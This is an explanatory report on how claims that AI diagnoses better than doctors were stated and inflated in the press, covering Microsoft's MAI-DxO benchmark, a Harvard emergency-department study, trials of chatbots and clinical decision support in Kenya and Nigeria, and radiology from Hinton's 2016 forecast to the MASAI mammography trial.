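The paper's summary compares the program with "generalist physicians". Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), calls the same people "experienced physicians" and later "experts". By the tracing method described earlier, this is the first change, and it happened inside Microsoft. The announcement also says the doctors worked "on the same tasks" as the program, but doesn't mention the 56 cases.

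King and Nori were open about other limits. They wrote of the system that "further testing is needed to assess its performance on more common, everyday presentations". They also reported that the doctors had worked "without access to colleagues, textbooks, or even generative AI", and defended this as "a fair comparison to raw human performance". They added, in a list of questions and answers, that the system was "not yet approved for clinical use" and that AI would complement doctors.

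Few headlines mentioned these limits. Mikhail's *Fortune* article, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025), kept the word "complex" but used the phrase "four times more accurately than doctors". It also described the system as trained on the US medical licensing exam, but the researchers did not train the underlying models, and the announcement mentioned the exam only as a kind of test they wanted to get beyond. OR Manager's *Microsoft AI outperforms doctors in diagnostic accuracy, cost efficiency* (2025) reported a score of 20% "for a panel of human doctors", but the doctors worked alone and it was the program that simulated a panel.

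Headlines in October 2026 were more varied. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, specified both the type of doctor and the type of case. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) mentioned the simulation. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) continued "Than Real Doctors" and mentioned the simulation only in the summary. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the comparison group most fairly, as general physicians with textbooks and the internet. However, its opening sentence describes a tool that "diagnoses patients step by step", although the test used case files instead of live patients.

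None of these headlines mentioned what the doctors could look up, although that affected the result more than anything else the researchers changed.

### Why the ratio fell

The *Science* version, published on 22 October 2026, added 325 records of emergency-department admissions to the 304 journal cases. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors, and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8%. According to the report, the doctors could consult reference materials for the journal cases, but it doesn't say whether they could for the emergency cases.

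Doctors without references scored 22% on the journal cases, according to Park Jeong-min (2026) of the South Korean news site iNews24 in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than a doctor"). That is close to the 2025 figure of 19.9%.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 65.6 |
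| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83.2% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47.1 |
| 2026, emergency records | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 33.5 |

The ratio of the program's accuracy to the doctors' fell from 4.3 to 2.3, almost entirely because the doctors' accuracy rose from 19.9% to 36.1%. That rise alone would have lowered the ratio to about 2.4, while the program's drop from 85.5% to 83.2% alone would have lowered it only to about 4.2. The 22% figure suggests that references account for most of the fall.

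The highest possible ratio also depends on the doctors' score. When they solve 36.1% of the cases, even a program that solved every case would score only about 2.8 times as high (100 / 36.1), so "four times" is impossible. On the emergency cases the limit is about 2.1. Comparing errors instead makes the program look better. The doctors made about 5.5 times as many errors as the program in the first comparison, 3.8 times as many with references and 2.7 times as many on the emergency cases. All of these ratios are correct, but a reader needs both percentages to make sense of any of them.

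Despite the new comparison, the Indian news site ummid.com repeated the old ratio the day after the *Science* paper appeared, in the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). The number is roughly right for doctors without references, but the headline compares the tool simply with "doctors".

### Do the cases and the doctors represent medical care?

Critics object first to the choice of cases. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked, "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" Doctors call rare diseases zebras because medical students are taught that hoofbeats usually mean horses, the common diseases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the program would diagnose a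 disease in someone who didn't have it.

That rate matters a great deal in ordinary practice. In a hypothetical example, one in 1,000 patients with a common complaint has a certain rare disease, and a program detects it nine times out of ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients, it would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one true one. A benchmark made up of difficult cases could not distinguish this program from one that raised far fewer false alarms.

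The emergency records only partly overcome this objection. They come from a hospital database, not a medical journal's selection of cases. But the patients had been admitted, so the set probably includes few of the people an emergency department examines and sends home. The *SDBench* website by Nori, Daswani and colleagues describes the records as "closer in form to discharge summaries". Doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a stay, when they usually know what was wrong, so what they include may point towards the diagnosis. The gatekeeper invents results to fill gaps in these records too.

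The other objection, which Park attributes to the technology site TechCrunch, is that the study used generalists, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The researchers had made a similar point in 2025, writing that it was unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases. They asked whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team, but they did not test a team.

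Researchers at Heidelberg University Hospital tested their own system, MIRA, on more than 500 emergency cases, according to *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news report. MIRA's diagnoses were right 87.8% of the time, against 78.1% for a panel of six doctors from different specialties, a ratio of 1.1. The cases and scoring differed from Microsoft's, so the two systems' ratios aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that MAI-DxO's lead would be considerably smaller against a stronger group of doctors, though it might not disappear.

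Defenders can reply that the program kept its lead in a fairer comparison, in which doctors with textbooks and the internet still trailed by 47 points. Any doctor who found the published answers online, as the researchers had originally feared, would have raised the doctors' 36.1% and narrowed that lead. The program also led by more than 33 points on cases that no journal had selected. And the test is closer to practice than earlier exams, which gave the program all the facts and a list of answers. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how researchers evaluate reasoning in medical language models, describes SDBench as "closely mimicking real clinical cases under uncertainty and cost constraints".

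The defenders have the stronger argument about capability. A lead of this size over generalists with references, on two different sets of cases, is strong evidence that the program is better than a lone generalist at diagnosing difficult cases from written information. The critics are right that this is narrower than "better than doctors". These tests did not compare MAI-DxO with specialists or teams, or include healthy patients, and nobody's treatment depended on its answers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) made the last point directly under its headline, saying that the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes".

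The scores may also understate what current software can do. For the 2025 paper, the researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, ranging from GPT-3.5 to then-new models such as o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December 2026, o3 was about 20 months old and newer generations had replaced all 15. The code that Microsoft released with the *Science* version runs GPT-5 by default, a model from August 2025. The models' age matters because, as Begeek's *DxO : l'IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) reports, results still depended heavily on the underlying model and the orchestrator added little on emergency cases.

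### "Medical superintelligence"

Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond that of any human. Microsoft put the word in the title of its 2025 announcement but did not define it in the text. The announcement came closest to explaining it when King and Nori argued that AI could combine a generalist's knowledge of many diseases with a specialist's deeper knowledge of a few, and so exceed "any individual physician" in many aspects of clinical reasoning. This is a plausible reading of the benchmark results, but reasoning about a case is only part of a doctor's work. The announcement acknowledged that doctors also have to handle ambiguity and win patients' trust.

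News outlets repeated the phrase, sometimes with a qualification. OR Manager passed on a remark from *Wired*'s report that the system was "a genuine step toward medical superintelligence", which implies that the goal had not been reached. Microsoft kept using the phrase after the ratio fell. Its October 2026 announcement was titled *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), which sounds more confident than the previous year's "path". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, again spoke of an important step towards medical superintelligence.

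GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports on scientists who consider current benchmarks inadequate for testing whether a system deserves the term. They want standardised, task-based tests that are as complex as real clinical work before hospitals deploy such systems.

Microsoft has arranged a test of that kind with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Reuters, the researchers will examine how well the tool can decide which people in emergency waiting rooms need care first. Many of those people will have ordinary complaints, and some will have nothing seriously wrong with them.

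## The Harvard emergency-department study and trials of AI in use

On 30 April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where Microsoft plans its waiting-room test, reported in *Science* that they had tested a language model on the records of 76 of the hospital's emergency patients. Given the records from triage, when a nurse decides how soon each patient needs a doctor, the model listed the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67% of the patients. Two experienced doctors working from the same records did so for 55% and 50%. News coverage soon turned this into a claim that AI could diagnose emergency patients better than doctors. The researchers concluded that such models urgently needed prospective trials, which follow the use of a system from a set starting point instead of testing it on past records. Several such studies now exist,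 with mixed results.

### Five sets of written cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments. Five tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, on written cases. The doctors' scores on these cases came from earlier studies.

| Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4, an older model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
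| 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | Right diagnosis on its list in 78.3%, and first on the list in 52% | Lower, on 70 of the cases | Lower, on 101 of the cases |
| 20 teaching cases in four stages, graded on how well the answer explained its reasoning | Perfect grade on 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Senior doctors 28 of 80, trainees 16 of 72 |
| 5 cases about what to do next for the patient | 89% | 42% | 34% with ordinary references, 41% with GPT-4 |
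| 6 diagnostic cases that nobody had ever published | 97% | 92% | 74% with ordinary references, 76% with GPT-4 |
| 5 cases about how likely a disease is before and after a test | Similar to GPT-4, slightly better overall | Close to o1-preview | 553 clinicians, whose estimates varied much more |

The researchers write in their abstract that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, but the detailed results are less uniform. On the six unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead over doctors using ordinary references was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 41, so chance could explain it. On the teaching cases, the model had no statistically significant lead in the number of "cannot-miss" diagnoses it listed, meaning dangerous conditions that a doctor has to rule out. Its lead on deciding what to do next was much clearer, at 48 points with an interval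 from 38 to 59, although this was measured on only five cases.

### The 76 emergency patients

For the sixth experiment, the researchers used the full version of o1, from December 2024, alongside GPT-4o. They randomly selected patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess. All of them were admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample excludes patients the department sent home.

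The researchers used each patient's record as it stood at three points. At triage, it contained little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and a nurse's note with a presumptive diagnosis. After the emergency doctor's examination, it also contained that doctor's findings and reasoning, laboratory results and written reports of any scans. On admission to the ward, it included the admitting doctors' assessment and plan.

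The model received only this text, without the scans, the patient's voice or any view of how ill the patient looked. The two doctors it was compared with also had only the text. Both were attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors), but in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine.

The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians, both members of the research team, worked out the final diagnosis from the complete record and graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The blinding held up well, with one grader answering "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. A list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close, so the model's 67% is the share of its lists that passed, not how often its first choice was right.

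| Point in time | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | o1's lead, in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) | 9 and 13 |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) | 8 and 15 |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) | 2 and 9 |

The model and both doctors did better with more information, and the model's lead over the better doctor nearly disappeared. Its lead over the other doctor grew slightly, then shrank. By the time patients were admitted, the two doctors' scores differed by seven patients, more than the gap between the model and the better doctor. The model's lead probably narrowed partly because the record by then contained the treating doctors' own conclusions, which any careful reader could adopt.

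With 76 patients, these percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval around the model's 67% at triage runs from about 56% to 77%, and the doctors' intervals run from 44% to 66% and from 39% to 61%. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle the matter, because all three judged the same patients. A patient whom both the model and a doctor got right is no help in deciding which is better. A paired test therefore counts only the *n* patients on whom they disagreed. If the doctor was right about *c* of these, fewer than half, the chance of so lopsided a split between two equally good diagnosticians is

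*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *c*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients out of *n*. The model's lead of nine over Doctor 1 could have come from 11 disagreements, split 10 to 1, and *p* would then be about 0.01. It could also have come from 25 disagreements, split 17 to 8, and *p* would be about 0.11. The same percentages can thus be strong or weak evidence. The researchers used a regression model that can allow for the repeated use of the same patients. It found significant differences at the first two points in time but not at admission.

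The study compared the model with only two doctors, so no test on the data can show how it compares with doctors in general. Another pair might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

### From "superhuman" to "out-diagnose"

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first released the work as a preprint titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. When they published it in *Science*, they dropped "superhuman" from the title and the text. Both versions call for prospective trials, and both describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mainly have to decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and who can go home.

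News coverage then broadened the claim further. Fortune (2026) presented the study as AI out-diagnosing doctors. It correctly described the two comparison doctors as internists but named the model as o1-preview, which was used only for the written cases. Smithsonian Magazine made the same error about the model, although it noted that the result rested on "written documentation alone".

The claim that AI can out-diagnose physicians in the emergency room inflates two of the five parts in particular. The comparator was two internists reading notes, but a reader will imagine emergency doctors with a patient in front of them. The claim also omits the human role, although nurses and doctors had questioned and examined the patients and written everything the model read.

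The phrase "real world" is harder to judge. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, as saying, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." The study used real records, without the tidying that editors do for a journal case, but the model's answers were not used in anyone's care. The study is good evidence that a model from 2024 could give a second opinion from sparse notes at least as well as these two internists, but it did not test what happens when somebody acts on that opinion.

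### The public with a chatbot

The older results in the first table suggest that doctors who use a model may not score as well as the model does alone. On the six unpublished cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors who could consult it scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% scored by doctors who couldn't.

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues found a much larger gap among the public in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

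Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), the journal's press release, reports that the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Accuracy was therefore about 60 percentage points lower for identifying the condition but only 12 points lower for choosing the action, where the models alone had been mediocre.

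The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. Users often left out details that the model needed. The models sometimes gave misleading information. Small changes in wording could also produce very different answers, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Users also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it".

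Some statements about this study also go further than its evidence. In the university's announcement, Payne warns that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". That may be true, but the trial's main finding was that chatbot users did no better than the other participants. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas a person with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to keep asking questions, though fear or pain may make the symptoms harder to describe.

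Evidence from people with real symptoms is more favourable. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on an AI symptom-checking platform. They looked at what patients intended to do and what care they then sought, and found that the platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services.

### A chatbot that takes the history

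A chatbot that asks questions can help people who don't know what to tell it. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) takes a medical history by text chat, choosing each question based on its current list of possible diagnoses and the information still missing. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess's primary care practice. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, and the doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript.

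A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but none had to. No stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, by the calculation used earlier for the gallbladders. The researchers list three occasions when supervisors spoke to the patient, including one when AMIE had treated a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) counts as many as six chats that supervisors corrected or added to.

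For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and the first one listed was right in 55 (56%). Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Patients were satisfied, and their attitudes to AI became more positive.

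The comparison with clinicians is hard to interpret because their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's. The clinicians could examine the patient, which AMIE could not, but they also had AMIE's list of diagnoses before the visit and may have taken some of their own from it. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis against which the researchers judged it. Its accuracy was still high among the 46 patients with a confirming test, though somewhat lower than among the rest.

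The study had no control group and excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. It shows that real patients can complete such a conversation under supervision, usually with a sensible result. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* omitted the supervision from its headline but reported in the text that doctors had monitored the conversations.

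### Doctors with diagnostic software

In September 2026, Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* reported that certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The finding came from ALLIANCE, a randomised trial that Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues released as a preprint on medRxiv. They gave 82 doctors in Germany and Norway three published cases of rare rheumatic disease. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union, and the other half used their normal resources.

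The doctors answered first without help and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. The headline is slightly wrong, because the software did improve the doctors' accuracy, but no more than a conventional search did. The software was much faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206 for the search.

The figures in RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) don't support Yesil Science's presentation of the trial as an example of raw capability failing to improve human decisions. Prof. Valmed, the software, was also right in 33.3% of cases when working alone, so it had little extra capability for the doctors to use. More worryingly, doctors using the software were 57% confident in their answers on average when only 33% were right, although doctors in the control group were overconfident too.

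*Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, a randomised trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), found clearer gains. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone, but they took longer, at 505 seconds per case against 287. ALLIANCE found the reverse pattern in the same specialty and with some of the same researchers, so neither result can be generalised to all diagnostic software.

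*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors made 736 decisions on questions about skin disease. The model's help raised their accuracy overall, but doctors also relied on it for some questions where its answer or citations were wrong. The researchers had not disclosed these errors in advance.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

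The largest trials with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training followed by an internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background while the officer types. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must read before continuing.

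*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinical officers who had the tool. Officers also seemed to learn from it, because the share of visits in which its first response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

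A randomised trial then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

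Reviewers in the trial were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool, and they found no sign that the tool was unsafe. Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported the improvement in decisions in its headline and the lack of a significant effect on patients directly underneath.

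The tool may still have helped individual patients despite that average. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it had prompted her to refer a child whose condition a specialist then confirmed, and that otherwise the child "would have just gone home". When treatment fails for only one patient in 50, even several such cases would barely change the total. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

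A study in Nigeria raises a different doubt, about whether better records mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a care plan, get feedback from a language model and revise the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient independently and later compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The feedback led the health workers to drop needless malaria tests but add needless tests for anaemia and urinary infection.

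A model that helps people write fuller notes will tend to impress reviewers who see only those notes. The reductions in error at Penda were also measured by reviewing records, so they may overstate the benefit to patients. But Penda's officers treated their patients and had months to get used to the tool, whereas the Nigerian health workers wrote plans that nobody carried out.

Health workers in both countries were imperfect at separating good AI advice from bad. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers followed only 20% in full. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a Kenyan study in which the AI made a harmful recommendation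 in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians at least partly adopted it in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

### The age of the models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced. The o1 model was almost 17 months old when *Science* published its results, and the three chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study were nearly two years old. Review accounts for part of the delay, since Brodeur and colleagues' paper appeared almost 11 months after they submitted it in June 2025.

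Published scores for diagnosis from written cases are therefore probably lower than current models would get. On the same 70 journal cases, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. Agweyu and colleagues also expect newer models to reason better, and call their own findings a "temporal benchmark".

It is much less clear that newer models would do better in use. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge could have added about five points at most. A further 60 points were lost in the models' conversations with users. A newer model might recover some of them by asking better questions, as AMIE does, but only another trial with real users can measure that.

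Clinics also sometimes prefer a faster model to the most capable one. Penda kept GPT-4o partly because it was quick, since a warning is of little use after the clinician has explained the treatment to the patient. The AMIE team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through because patients were waiting too long for replies.

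## Radiology: ten years of claims about replacing doctors

People predicted that AI would replace radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, several years before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Enough time has passed to compare the earliest predictions with what happened.

### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

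Hinton argued that deep learning could "get a lot more experience" than a person, as quoted in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*. A radiologist sees a limited number of scans in a career, whereas a neural network can train on as many as its developers can collect. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the argument seemed compelling because success at classifying images had set off the AI boom. Two other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage and did not object. But Hinton based the argument on a general trend, not on a trial in any hospital.

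Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would outperform radiologists from his advice to stop training them. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading scans is most of the job, regulators and insurers will accept a report no doctor has checked, and demand for scans won't grow.

Later accounts often broadened the prediction. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* describes it as a forecast that AI would do everything radiologists can do within five years. The person who started the forum thread took it to mean that radiologists would be "completely replaceable" by November 2026, apart from legal requirements. In the quoted remark, Hinton said only that deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and he allowed that this might take ten years.

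In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that the 2016 remark was too broad and had referred only to image analysis. AuntMinnie reported that Hinton admitted being wrong about the timing but not the direction. Hinton's revised forecast is that AI and radiologists will interpret most scans together. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now thinks AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

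### CheXNet and the studies like it

A year after Hinton's remark, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University released CheXNet, a neural network, in a paper whose title claimed "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia on chest X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a later review, classifies the work as a retrospective study of 112,120 images, meaning that it used existing X-rays. Other software had labelled these images by searching the radiologists' reports for disease names.

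The comparison with doctors used only 420 of the X-rays and four radiologists. CheXNet had an F1 score of 0.435, and the radiologists averaged 0.387. F1 runs from 0 to 1, rising with the true cases found and falling with false alarms. Both scores are low, partly because the researchers judged each reader against the labels of other readers, not a laboratory test, and radiologists often disagree about pneumonia. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history, earlier scans or a side view of the chest, which they would often have in a hospital.

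"Radiologist-level" was therefore accurate for one disease, on one kind of image, compared with four people who had less information than usual. A reader could easily take it to mean that the software could do a radiologist's work.

Many studies had the same weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) reviewed research that compared deep learning with expert clinicians on medical images. It found ten randomised trials, only two of which had published results. Of 81 non-randomised studies, nine were prospective and six took place in a real clinical setting. The median number of experts in the comparison group was four, the same number as in the CheXNet study.

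Yet 61 of the 81 studies stated in their abstracts that AI performed at least as well as clinicians, and only 31 said that further prospective research was needed. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 to be at high risk of bias. Outsiders could rarely check the results, because researchers withheld at least some data in 95% of the studies and at least some code in 93%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the review with the same method since. The closest recent review, *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), covers newer technology. It mapped 557 studies of medical AI agents published between January 2022 and July 2026, and found that most of the evidence still comes from public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small groups of expert judges. It doesn't count inflated abstracts, so it can't show whether researchers now describe their results more carefully.

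### The MASAI trial

The best evidence in radiology comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) included 105,934 women who had mammograms at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned them to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

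In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

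| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists read each mammogram 1.15 times on average, compared with 2.07 times in the standard group, which meant 44% fewer readings.

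The result for interval cancers is weaker than some coverage suggests. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not increase these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which announced the final results, includes "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. There were fewer cases, but the trial did not establish that AI caused the reduction. "Missed" is also slightly misleading, since some interval cancers grow after the screening and could not have been seen on the mammogram.

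The trial did find a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

- with AI support: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- standard reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Finding a cancer early often helps the patient, but some of these 76 might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many lives, if any, the earlier diagnoses saved.

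MASAI still supports a strong claim about benefit. It was a large randomised trial in a routine screening programme, and its control group received standard care. The software it tested is several years old, so newer versions may do better. But the trial doesn't support any claim about replacing radiologists, because a human read every mammogram.

Another Swedish study comes closer to testing replacement. Karin Dembrower and colleagues found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist were each on par with two radiologists at reading screening mammograms. Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher, told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Strand's wording is careful, because reading is only one of a radiologist's many tasks.

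Results also vary between places. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, pooled the accuracy of AI systems working alone. On average, a system would rank a mammogram with cancer above one without it about 89% of the time. In a new screening programme, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The review concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement.

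### Software that reports scans by itself

Some software already issues reports that no doctor checks. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. It is an ophthalmology tool that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes.

In 2022, the European Union cleared ChestLink, a program made by Oxipit. The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reports that ChestLink reads chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may report only the X-rays it classifies as normal, and a radiologist reads the rest.

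In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a similar European certification for mammograms. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the software may report mammograms without a radiologist only when it classifies them as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read all the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it excludes women who see a doctor about a lump or other symptoms.

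Vara defines an autonomous system as one that reports a case in place of a radiologist rather than alongside one. By that definition, its claim of autonomy is accurate for the mammograms the software clears but would be inflated for breast screening as a whole.

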